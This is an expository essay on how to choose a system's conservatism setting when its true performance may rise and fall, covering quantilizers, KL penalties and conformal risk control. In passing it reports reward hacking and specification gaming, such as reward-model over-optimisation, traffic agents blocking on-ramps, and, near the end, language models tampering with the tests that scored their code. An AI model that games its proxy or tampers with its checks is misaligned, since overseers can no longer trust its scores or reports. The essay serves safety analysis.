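# Choosing how cautious to make a system when its performance curve is unknown and may rise and fall

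## What a conservatism setting controls and what its performance curve shows

Many AI systems start from behaviour that people already accept and depart from it in search of something better. Often one number, the *conservatism setting*, limits how far the system may depart. At one extreme the system copies the accepted behaviour, and at the other it does whatever scores best on a measured goal. Choosing the setting is hard because results may not steadily improve or steadily worsen as it changes, and the designer usually cannot predict which way they will go.

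A navigation app illustrates the difficulty. A commuter has driven the same slow but reliable road to work for years. Her app has a slider that limits how many minutes of the trip can be on roads she has never used, and the app picks the route with the shortest predicted time within that limit. At zero, she drives her usual road. At five minutes, the app finds a short cut behind the station and she saves a little time. At ten, it sends her past a school at drop-off time, which the prediction doesn't account for, and she arrives later than she did on her usual road. At fifteen, the route can reach the motorway, and she saves more time than at any lower setting. At twenty, it takes her down a lane where a flooded ford blocks her way.

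As the allowance grew, the predicted time could only shorten or stay the same, because a bigger allowance includes every route that a smaller one did. A driver can't learn about the school or the ford from the app's estimate.

### The terms

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A *trusted policy* is one that people already accept as safe enough, such as doing nothing, imitating people or keeping the present system. For the commuter, it is taking the usual road. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) allows any existing policy to serve as the trusted policy, provided its average loss stays within what the user tolerates. The *strict end* is the setting at which the system follows the trusted policy. A *stricter* setting is nearer to that end, and a *looser* one is further from it.

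The *proxy* is the measured goal that the system optimises in place of the true one. The app's proxy is predicted driving time, but the commuter wants to get to work on time in a dry car. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate a crowd of human drivers. Average speed looks like a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated under ordinary driving. But a system that optimised average speed alone blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

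A *possible world* is a complete hypothesis about the environment and the true goal that the evidence has not ruled out. It is complete in that it specifies the probability and value of each result of any course of action. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use models of the environment, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's next observation and reward after any history. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, varies the goal instead. The true performance of an action a is U(a) + I(a), where U is the reward the designer wrote down and I is the part the designer left out. I is unknown, and each candidate for it gives a different possible world.

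Here s is the setting and w is a possible world. The *performance curve* in w is the function f_w(s), the average true result when a system with setting s acts in w. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of function for chatbots, plotting the expected true quality of the answers against a parameter of the answer-picking procedure. A *monotone* curve only rises or only falls. A *peak* is a setting where a small move either way makes the result worse. A *dip* is a worse stretch between two better ones, like the one the school run causes. A *cliff* is a large drop between two nearly equal settings, as when nineteen minutes keeps the commuter out of the water and twenty does not.

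The *safety floor* is the lowest performance the designer will accept, usually that of the trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues justify this choice by noting that a designer whose optimised system does worse than its starting policy may be better off keeping that policy. In their traffic simulator, the human-like starting policy scored about −2,280 on the true measure, while the system that optimised the proxy without restraint scored about −57,380.

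Some methods measure risk instead of performance. Risk here means an average loss or a rate of violations, so lower is better. The *risk tolerance*, written α, is the risk the user is willing to accept. For a system that answers medical questions, α = 0.05 might allow one false claim in twenty on average. To check a setting against α, the designer needs *calibration data*, which are held-out examples with known losses, used only to choose the setting. A *monotone risk* never rises as the setting gets stricter. For example, if a system returns a list of possible diagnoses and a stricter setting adds more of them, the risk of missing the right one is monotone, because adding a diagnosis can't remove the right one from the list. Performance can still fall as the setting gets stricter, because a list of every disease in the textbook would be useless even though it includes the right one.

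### Five families of setting

A *quantilizer* is a system that picks at random from the top fraction q of trusted actions, ranked by the proxy. If a hundred trusted actions are equally likely and q is 0.1, it picks one of the ten with the best proxy scores, so each of those ten has a one in ten chance of being chosen instead of one in a hundred. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the design. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), its expected cost at q = 0.1 is at most ten times that of the trusted policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to choosing an apple at random from a large heap with a single rotten one, and asks where the trusted actions would come from.

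The most familiar family of conservatism settings is used in training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to score well on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective as the average reward score minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, which is often the same language model at an earlier stage. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(score/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 90 per cent and answer B 10 per cent, and the reward model scores B one point higher. The new policy gives B a probability of about 11 per cent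 when β = 10, 23 per cent when β = 1, and 94 per cent when β = 0.2.

An impact penalty reduces the system's reward when it changes its surroundings. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, subtract λ times a measure of how much an action alters the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. In their small grid worlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 but also ended the episode, which incurred a penalty of λ. The net reward was therefore 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never reached the goal.

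Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent ranks its hypotheses about the environment by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches β, such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those hypotheses. A mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, takes over when the mentor looks likely to do better than that worst case.

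Prinster and colleagues cap the likelihood ratio between an optimised policy and a trusted one. Wherever the optimised policy makes an action more than β times as likely as the trusted policy does, they cut the action's probability to β times its probability under the trusted policy. They then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. With a very small β, the cap applies to every action, so the rescaling gives back the trusted policy.

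| Setting | Symbol | Looser when | Towards the strict end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of trusted actions in a quantilizer | q | smaller | imitates the trusted policy (q = 1) |
| Weight on departure from a reference model | β | smaller | stays at the reference model |
| Weight on impact | λ | smaller | takes only actions with no measured impact, such as doing nothing |
| Share of belief that a pessimistic agent guards against | β | smaller | leaves more decisions to the mentor |
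| Cap on likelihood ratios | β | larger | returns to the trusted policy |

This section describes settings as "stricter" or "looser" because a larger number doesn't always mean more caution. β stands for three different things here, and a larger β has the opposite effect for the cap. Carey calls q the "leniency", although raising it makes a quantilizer stricter. Khalaf and colleagues weight departure from the reference model by 1/λ, so a larger λ is looser, the reverse of Turner's λ. In *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023), a larger λ means bolder decisions in the theorems but more cautious ones in the robot experiment.

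A conservatism setting controls how far a system can depart from its reference behaviour, but it does not improve the proxy the system optimises. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticises the reference-model penalty on these grounds, because a system that maximises a faulty goal inside a smaller region is still maximising a faulty goal. The paper also points out that some recent large-scale training of language models succeeds without such a penalty.

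### Proxy, truth and guarantee

Three curves run over the same range of settings, and it is easy to look at one and think of another.

The designer can see the proxy curve by running the system at each setting and recording the proxy score. The score normally rises as the setting gets looser, because the optimiser has more options to choose from.

The performance curve is the true curve, which is hidden in practice. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) called the two scores "proxy" and "gold". They could plot the gold score only because they used a large reward model in place of human judges, whose labels would have cost too much. The two curves can diverge. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) found that accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as a program chose the best-scoring answer from ever larger batches.

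Between them there is sometimes a third curve, a guaranteed lower bound. This is a level that true performance cannot fall below so long as certain assumptions hold. Laidlaw and colleagues prove one for proxies that correlate with the true reward under the trusted policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are improvements over the trusted policy, in standard deviations. The correlation is r, and χ² measures how far the system's situations and actions have drifted from those the trusted policy produces. Take r = 0.8 and three hypothetical systems, each looser than the last, with proxy gains of 1.0, 1.5 and 1.7 and drifts of 1, 4 and 9. The guaranteed gains are 0.5, 0.375 and −0.125, so the guarantee falls even as the proxy gain rises. The negative bound means the proof no longer rules out a loss, though the third system may still perform very well. Computing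 the bound requires a value for r, which takes some knowledge of the true reward, so the bound is of little use to a designer without that knowledge.

### Two aims

A designer may want to stay above the safety floor or to find the best setting, and these are different tasks. The commuter stays above her floor by leaving the slider at zero, but she has to learn about the motorway to find her best setting.

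In *Better safe than sorry*, Schulz, Huys and colleagues (2016) asked participants to find the highest point of an unknown function while avoiding outputs below a threshold. Participants seemed to first judge which points were safe and then choose the best of those. Prinster and colleagues instead combine both aims in one problem, maximising the expected reward subject to an expected loss of at most α.

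Safe Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods that try settings one at a time, using only those they can show to be safe. Its theorems treat safety and performance separately. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) proves that the search is safe, and then that it comes within a small margin of the best setting it can reach from its safe starting points. The second guarantee does not cover better settings that the search cannot reach from those points.

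The limit can also be either a maximum or a minimum. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) contrasts a quantity that should not go too high, such as the dose in a clinical trial, with performance that must not fall too low, such as that of a drone that might crash. A safety floor is a minimum, as in the drone example.

### Three possible worlds

In this example with invented numbers, a system has six levels of looseness, from 0 to 5, and the designer's evidence rules out all but three possible worlds.

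| Looseness level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A (one peak) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| World B (two peaks) | 0 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 6 | 1 |
| World C (cliff) | 0 | 2 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

Level 0 is the strictest setting. Every entry gives true performance relative to the trusted policy in the same world, so the first column is all zeros even if the trusted policy does better in some worlds than in others. A positive entry means better performance than the trusted policy. The safety floor is 0, so any negative entry is below it.

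Each row is one performance curve. In World A, performance climbs to a peak of 5 at level 3 and then declines. In World B, it peaks at levels 2 and 4 and dips at levels 1 and 3. In World C, it rises by 2 at the first step, falls sharply between levels 1 and 2, and stays just as low at every looser level.

The designer chooses the column (the level) but not the row (the world). At level 3, the system gains 5 in World A, loses 2 in World B and loses 20 in World C. The table leaves out the proxy, which could rise by the same amount at every step in all three worlds. In that case, watching it would not help the designer tell them apart. The table also gives no probabilities, so a designer who thinks World C is far-fetched needs other grounds for that judgement.

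## Why no setting beyond trusted behaviour is safe in every possible world

The commuter has never driven through the ford, so her record of trips on her usual road would look the same whether or not the ford floods. Any method that picks an allowance from that record must pick the same allowance in both cases. If it picks twenty minutes, she saves time when the ford is dry and gets stuck when it isn't.

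The same argument works for any system with a conservatism setting:

1. A selection rule takes the designer's observations and returns a setting.
2. If two possible worlds produce the same observations, the rule returns the same setting in both. A rule that uses random numbers returns each setting with the same probability in both.
3. For every setting looser than the strict end, the evidence leaves open at least one world in which that setting falls below the safety floor.
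4. So whichever looser setting the rule returns, it fails in some world that the designer can't rule out.

The first two steps are close to definitions, so the dispute is over the third. That step is false if the designer knows enough about the curve to rule out the bad worlds, and it has little bearing on a setting she has already tested thoroughly.

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) uses the example of Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two buildings, each a thousand feet tall, in 1974. A walker can practise on a similar wire a few feet off the ground. But if wind shakes only the high wire, practice goes just as well as it would if there were no wind. Practice makes the real walk safer only if the two wires behave alike, so the paper's method needs a limit on how differently they can behave. Roderick and colleagues write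 that without prior knowledge, nobody can guarantee the safety of the first step of learning or of the steps after it.

### Checking the three worlds

In the three-world table, every level from 1 to 5 falls below the floor of 0 somewhere:

| Level | Worlds in which it falls below 0 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | −1 |
| 2 | C | −20 |
| 3 | B and C | −20 |
| 4 | C | −20 |
| 5 | A and C | −20 |

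Worlds A and C give identical results at levels 0 and 1, but at level 2 World A gains 4 and World C loses 20. A designer who has measured levels 0 and 1 perfectly still can't tell which of the two she is in. She can safely stay at level 1, but she only learned it was safe by trying it, and in World B that trial would have put her below the floor.

The result depends on which worlds are in the table. Removing World C would make levels 2 and 4 safe, and removing World B would make level 1 safe. Removing World A wouldn't make any looser level safe.

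The designer can sometimes hedge by picking a level at random. Suppose one level gains 3 in the first of two worlds and loses 1 in the second, while another level does the reverse. A coin flip between them gains 1 on average in both worlds, although the level it picks may still be the wrong one. In the three-world table, no random choice among levels beyond trusted behaviour avoids an average loss in every world. To avoid one in World C, the designer must pick level 1 at least ten times as often as all the looser levels together. But in World B, ten turns at level 1 lose 10 points, and one turn at the best looser level gains only 6.

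### Far-fetched worlds

An obvious objection is that the argument allows absurd worlds. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a theorem that is open to the same objection. In the paper, an agent sees a reward signal that may differ from the true reward, and both range from 0 to 1. Every world has a counterpart in which each true reward is replaced by 1 minus that reward, so 0.9 becomes 0.1, and the corruption changes so that the agent sees the same signal. A policy that collects a total true reward of 80 over a hundred steps in one world collects 20 in the other.

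If an agent cannot tell which rewards are corrupt, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as the worst policy's. Regret is the shortfall from what an agent that knew the true world would have earned. In one example, a household robot receives full reward for standing in the shower. Either that reward or the reward for baking cakes may be corrupt, and the robot has no way to find out which.

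Everitt and colleagues call this unsurprising, since a signal that could be corrupt in any way has no connection to the truth. The argument about conservatism settings is limited in the same way, because it allows for every possible world. A designer may reject it because she thinks some looser setting is safe in every credible world, but then she needs a reason to rule out the worlds where that setting is unsafe.

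Giving the far-fetched worlds a low probability doesn't restore the guarantee. Everitt and colleagues also study an agent that knows its signal may be corrupt and maximises expected true reward. They construct a set of worlds with at most two corrupt states in each. In the worst of these, the agent's long-run regret per step is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With a hundred such states, the regret is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The agent settles on the state that its prior beliefs favour, but that state is the worst one in another world with the same observations. Probabilities may still be a sensible basis for a decision, but they don't guarantee a good outcome.

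### The strict end

A system that copies the trusted policy exactly can't do worse than that policy. If "safe" means only doing no worse, the strictest setting is safe by definition.

A user usually wants the system to meet a set standard, such as no more than one false claim in twenty. Someone then has to know that the trusted policy meets that standard, and the literature generally assumes that it does. Roderick and colleagues' first assumption is that their agent starts with a set of safe actions. Carey proves that only imitation has any guarantee when the hidden part of the goal is unrestricted, but even this result assumes a limit on the demonstrations' average hidden loss.

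A good record supports the assumption that a fallback setting is safe, but does not prove it. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) report an object-detection experiment in which the fallback setting had a measured risk of about 0.32 against a tolerance of 0.33. They point out that this estimate alone does not establish that the true risk is within the tolerance.

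The trusted policy can also stop being safe. For example, the commuter's usual road may flood next winter. Prinster and colleagues, who use past data from a trusted policy to judge new ones, note that they assume a stationary environment, meaning one that responds to actions as it did before. A copy of the trusted policy may be imperfect too. Carey's imitators learned from a finite set of recorded games, so they only approximated the behaviour that the theorems describe.

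### What more data can add

More data from the trusted policy would make the designer more certain about the strict settings, but she would learn nothing about a setting that leads to actions the trusted policy never takes. Proxy scores from the looser settings wouldn't show whether those settings are safe either, since the scores can be the same in every possible world.

True results from the looser settings help if there are enough of them in the right places. *Stable Policy Learning* (2026) describes two worlds that differ only in whether a treatment helps or harms a rare group. The data come from a randomised trial in which each person has an even chance of treatment. The group gets rarer as the trial gets larger, and no learning method can reliably tell the two worlds apart. Treating a random half of the rare group without looking at the data has a worst case of the same order as the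 best worst case any method can achieve.

The standard way of choosing a setting can fail even with the most favourable data, where the designer can test every setting on the same held-out examples and see the true loss each time.

### The standard rule

The rule comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. Suppose there are n calibration examples, and L₁(s) to Lₙ(s) are their losses at setting s. The rule picks the loosest setting for which

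(L₁(s) + … + Lₙ(s) + L_max) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here L_max is the largest possible loss. Adding it amounts to assuming that the next case will go as badly as possible. If no setting passes, the rule returns the strictest setting.

In the system that lists possible diagnoses, a stricter setting gives a longer list, and the loss is 1 if the list omits the right diagnosis. With 20 past patients and α = 0.2, a setting passes if (misses + 1)/21 is at most 0.2, which allows at most three misses. If lists of one, two and three diagnoses omit the right one for eight, five and three patients respectively, the rule picks lists of three.

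To see why this works, we can compare the rule with a chooser who also knows the outcome for patient 21, the next to arrive. This chooser wants the shortest list that misses at most a fifth of all 21 patients, which means at most four. Any list length that passes the rule's test, with at most three misses among the first 20 patients, also meets this limit, because patient 21 can add at most one miss. So the rule's list is at least as long as the informed chooser's.

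Monotonicity means that a longer list never does worse. The rule's list is at least as long as the informed chooser's, so patient 21 does at least as well with it. If the patients all come from the same population, patient 21 is equally likely to be any of the 21. The informed chooser's list therefore misses the right diagnosis with a probability of at most 4/21, or about 0.19, and the probability for the rule's list is no higher.

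The theorem also requires that the loss at the strict end never exceeds α, which a list of every disease satisfies. In a test on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 calibration images and set α at 0.1. The system missed an average of 0.0987 of the polyp area over 1,000 random splits of the data.

Without monotonicity, the rule's setting is still at least as strict as the informed chooser's, but a stricter setting may be worse. The commuter is later with an allowance of ten minutes than with fifteen. Prinster and colleagues call monotonicity "necessary and sufficient" for this step of the proof. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, traces the difficulty to stability, meaning how much the loss can change when one example is added to or removed from the calibration data. Monotone losses make the rule stable enough for the guarantee,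 but other losses may not.

### How the rule fails

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove by counterexample that, without monotonicity, the rule's expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever tolerance the user sets. Aldirawi and colleagues analyse the same counterexample to see how the failure depends on the number of settings and examples.

Suppose there are m bad settings and a strict end that never causes a loss. On each example, each bad setting causes a loss of 1 with probability p > α, independently of the other settings and examples. The right choice is the strict end.

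The rule goes wrong if any bad setting gets lucky on the calibration data. Let q be the chance that one bad setting looks safe (this q has nothing to do with the quantilizer's fraction). All m bad settings look unsafe with probability (1 − q)^m, and the rule then returns the strict end, with no loss. Otherwise it returns a bad setting, which causes a loss on the next example with probability p. The expected loss is therefore

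p × (1 − (1 − q)^m)

With 20 examples and α = 0.2, a setting looks safe if it causes three losses or fewer, as in the diagnosis example. If p = 0.4, a bad setting causes eight losses on average and has about a 0.016 chance of causing three or fewer.

| Number of bad settings (m) | Chance that at least one looks safe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
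| 1,000 | nearly 1 | 0.40 |

The expected loss passes the tolerance of 0.2 once there are 44 bad settings. With ten bad settings it stays well within the tolerance, but the designer still has about a 15 per cent chance of deploying a setting with twice the loss she agreed to accept. The other 85 per cent or so of the time, she ends up at the harmless strict end.

The losses approach the maximum only in extreme cases. With 20 examples and the same tolerance, p = 0.99 could push the expected loss above 0.98, but a setting that bad looks safe so rarely that there would have to be about 4 × 10³¹ of them before at least one reliably looked safe. Failures like the one at m = 100 are the more practical worry.

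The example also assumes that luck at one setting is independent of luck at the next. Neighbouring settings often give the same result on the same case, so a hundred settings may give far fewer than a hundred separate chances to be lucky. If all hundred always gave identical results, the expected loss would be 0.006, the same as with one setting.

Increasing the number of examples from 20 to 100 reduces the expected loss at m = 100 from 0.32 to about 0.0002. Aldirawi and colleagues show that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings. But the improvement depends on knowing the true losses at every setting, on future cases resembling past ones, and on the strictest setting being known to be safe. The rule can also be adapted to losses that are not monotone, but this requires more data or more caution.

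### Assumptions that can restore a guarantee

Each of the following assumptions excludes some of the bad worlds. A limit on how sharply performance can change between neighbouring settings excludes sudden cliffs, so a limit of 8 points per level would remove World C from the table. A safe strict end, together with enough measurements of true loss at every setting, keeps the risk of choosing a bad setting that tested well by luck small. A bound on hidden loss limits the harm that the proxy misses. If the designer knows that no catastrophe can happen within a certain distance of the strict end, she can search for improvements within that distance.

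An assumption of this kind protects the user only if it is true and the system relies on it. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) examines SafeOpt, a popular method of safe Bayesian optimisation whose safety proof needs valid bounds on the unknown performance curve. As far as the researchers knew, every implementation had used rules of thumb instead of those bounds and so lost the guarantee.

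## Judging which shapes the curve can take

A designer needs evidence about how similar curves behave to rule out a cliff or a second peak. Most of the measured curves come from language models, which developers commonly loosen in two ways. One is to train the model against a reward model, where longer training or a weaker penalty makes the system looser. The other is *best-of-n* sampling, in which the unchanged model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With n = 1 this is the original model, and a larger n is looser.

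### One peak

Gao and colleagues measured the classic curves in 2022. Their gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used its verdicts to train proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and followed the gold score, which rose, flattened out and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the results:

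best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a and b are fitted constants. In the reinforcement learning runs, only b changed with the size of the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peaks came later and were higher.

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2 with a gain of 1, which corresponds to n of about 150. At n = 300 the gain is still 0.99, and it doesn't return to zero until n is about 24 million. Overshooting a smooth peak like this one loses little gain, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

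The same hump appears in other studies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to training methods that have no separate reward model. A quadratic in d fits about as well, so the data support the hump more than the exact formula. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions was rewarded for satisfying a checklist. Its true score on a harder medical test peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72 per cent. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

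More data for the proxy raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tried values of n up to 8,192. The gain at the peak grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that formula, going from 300,000 comparisons to 150 million would add only about three quarters as much as going from 600 to 300,000. Their theory also suggests loosening the system as data increases, with the KL budget growing with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A budget that grows faster risks over-optimising the proxy.

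A penalty on KL divergence, the obvious tool for stopping near the peak, has a mixed record. In Gao's experiments, a penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, so it offered no better trade-off. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on an 8-billion-parameter model. The model gamed the training judge in similar ways in all five runs, though a much larger weight might have helped.

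A stronger penalty can do harm. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had been suppressing a model's tendency to cheat. A stronger penalty pulled the model back towards the reference model's mix of honest and cheating answers, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. Staying close to the reference model helps only if it behaves better than the model that training would otherwise produce.

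A small KL divergence does not show that the system is still near the strict end. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a model as it learned to answer legal questions. Between training steps 15 and 45, its score on 84 held-out questions dropped from 42 correct to 28, while the measured KL divergence stayed below 0.01.

### When a single peak can be proved

An imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. This proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n keeps improving.

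For best-of-n, the shape depends on how true quality varies with proxy rank. Rank the model's possible answers by proxy score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at rank u. The highest of n random ranks has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, so the average true quality of the chosen answer is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, more of the chosen answers come from the top ranks. At n = 64, about half come from the top 1 per cent.

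*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that V never has more turning points than Q. Best-of-n can smooth out a bump in Q but can't create one. So if Q only rises, so does V. If Q rises to one peak and then falls, V has at most one peak, and a developer who stops at the first n where V no longer improves has found V's highest value.

Suppose Q(u) = u − u¹⁰. True quality rises until about the 77th percentile of proxy score and then falls to zero at the very top. The integral works out as

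V(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10)

This is 0.41 at n = 1, 0.52 at n = 3, 0.41 again at n = 10 and 0.08 at n = 100.

With best-of-n, the curve can turn more than once even when the true reward is bounded. Khalaf and colleagues had earlier stated a broader theorem that rules this out, claiming that for best-of-n and similar methods, any bounded true reward gives a curve that is either monotone or has a single turning point. Adding u¹⁰⁰ to the Q above gives a counterexample. Answers in roughly the top 1 per cent become good again and quality still lies between 0 and 1, but V now climbs to 0.55 at n = 4, dips to 0.45 at n = 26, and rises to 0.58 at n = 100 and 0.92 at n = 1,000. The proof fails because it relies on a result about averaging a fixed function, whereas the function being averaged here changes with n.

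The error matters in practice because Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem to classify curves and find their peaks. They list four shapes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. They distinguish these shapes by whether true quality is rising or falling at the two ends of the proxy ranking. In the example with u¹⁰⁰, true quality rises at both ends, so their rule would predict steady improvement even though the curve dips.

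The search method HedgeTune needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and solves for the n at which the slope of V is zero. In the first example, the solution is the square root of 10, or about 3.2, which rounds to the correct answer of 3. In the second example, the slope is zero at the dip as well as at the peak, so the method could return the worst nearby setting.

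The method works well when the curve has one peak. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on a 1.4-billion-parameter model with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The method found the peak in the runs where over-optimisation appeared. In runs where the proxy conflicted with true quality throughout, the best choice was to stay with the reference model.

So the designer has to find out whether Q itself has a single peak, which requires true scores. Gui and colleagues tested real reward models on public collections of answers to questions with checkable solutions, and found that failures at the top of the ranking were rare and all occurred in code generation. They also provoked a failure by having one reward model score answers to mathematics problems without being given the problems. The best n dropped from 64 to 4, and accuracy then fell by about six percentage points by n = 256.

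### Cliffs

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty proxies for the true reward across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, managing a pandemic, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. They increased the agents' capability, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

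One of the sudden falls came when agents with larger networks blocked on-ramps to raise average speed, as in Laidlaw's traffic example. Agents with small networks let their cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the other drivers slightly. In the pandemic task, the larger agents imposed restrictions much earlier. That kept both infections and average restrictions low, but it ignored the political cost of restricting people who could see no sign of an outbreak.

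In most of the tasks, proxy and true reward were positively correlated even in the trained agents, so a positive correlation is weak evidence against a cliff. Pan and colleagues varied capability rather than a conservatism setting, so their results apply mostly to upgrades, where a setting that was safe for a small network may lie beyond the cliff for a larger one.

If a proxy occasionally makes enormous errors, a penalty on KL divergence may fail to restrain the system at all. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, trace this to *heavy-tailed* error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Incomes are an example, since the highest earner in a large crowd may make more than everyone else combined. Heights have a light tail, since nobody is ten times taller than average.

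The KL penalty is large when a system makes rare outputs common, but very small when it makes them only slightly less rare. With a heavy tail, that slight change is enough to raise the average proxy score. Suppose the reference model produces an answer with a proxy score of at least x with probability 1/x², and that these scores are pure error. A new policy copies the reference model almost all the time but produces such answers with probability 10/x. They then contribute at least 10 to its average proxy score, whatever x is. The table compares the KL penalty in this case with that for a light tail, where the original probability is e⁻ˣ.

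| Score x | How often the new policy reaches it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, the penalty for the trick stays near 10. With the heavy tail, it falls almost to zero and would stay small even for a bigger gain in proxy score. Under the heavy tail, some policy therefore earns a huge net reward however large the penalty weight, while its true performance is no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, loosening the penalty can raise true performance without limit, provided true performance has no ceiling.

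The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find one. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They then searched for word sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would have added about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the reward by only 0.026. They caution that errors in practice probably depend on quality, and that future reward signals may have heavier tails.

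Best-of-n limits the damage because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before. In the last row of the table, the policy makes a one-in-a-trillion event ten million times as likely, whereas best-of-100 could make it at most 100 times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses this limit to show that, for a broad family of reward distributions, the reward from best-of-n can grow no faster than a power of log n.

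Gui and colleagues studied best-of-n with proxies equal to the true reward plus independent error. As n grows, V keeps rising towards the best possible quality if the error is Gaussian (bell-shaped), levels off if the error has exponential tails on both sides, and eventually falls back to the quality of a random answer if the error has heavy tails. If the error is instead largest for the worst answers, even Gaussian error can push the result below random choice.

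### Several peaks

The best-known curve with two good stretches is *double descent*, from ordinary machine learning. As a network grows or trains for longer, its error on new examples falls, rises and then falls again. Nakkiran and colleagues documented this for image classifiers in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). The error rises around the point where the network can only just fit all its training examples, including any with wrong labels, and has to learn an irregular function to do so. A network well past that point can fit them in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother one.

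Double descent can also appear as a designer weakens regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. If she stops as soon as the error starts to rise, she may miss a weaker penalty that works better. Double descent concerns errors on new examples and involves no faulty proxy, so it is only an analogy for systems that exploit flaws in their goals.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found a closer case. They trained two small language models on programming problems and let them tamper with the tests that scored their work. In roughly the first ten training steps, the models often tried to tamper and mostly failed. They then turned to solving the problems honestly until about step 25, when they started tampering again, this time using a method that worked. Both models followed this pattern in all five repeat runs. A developer who checked at step 5 and again at step 20 would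 have concluded that the problem was going away.

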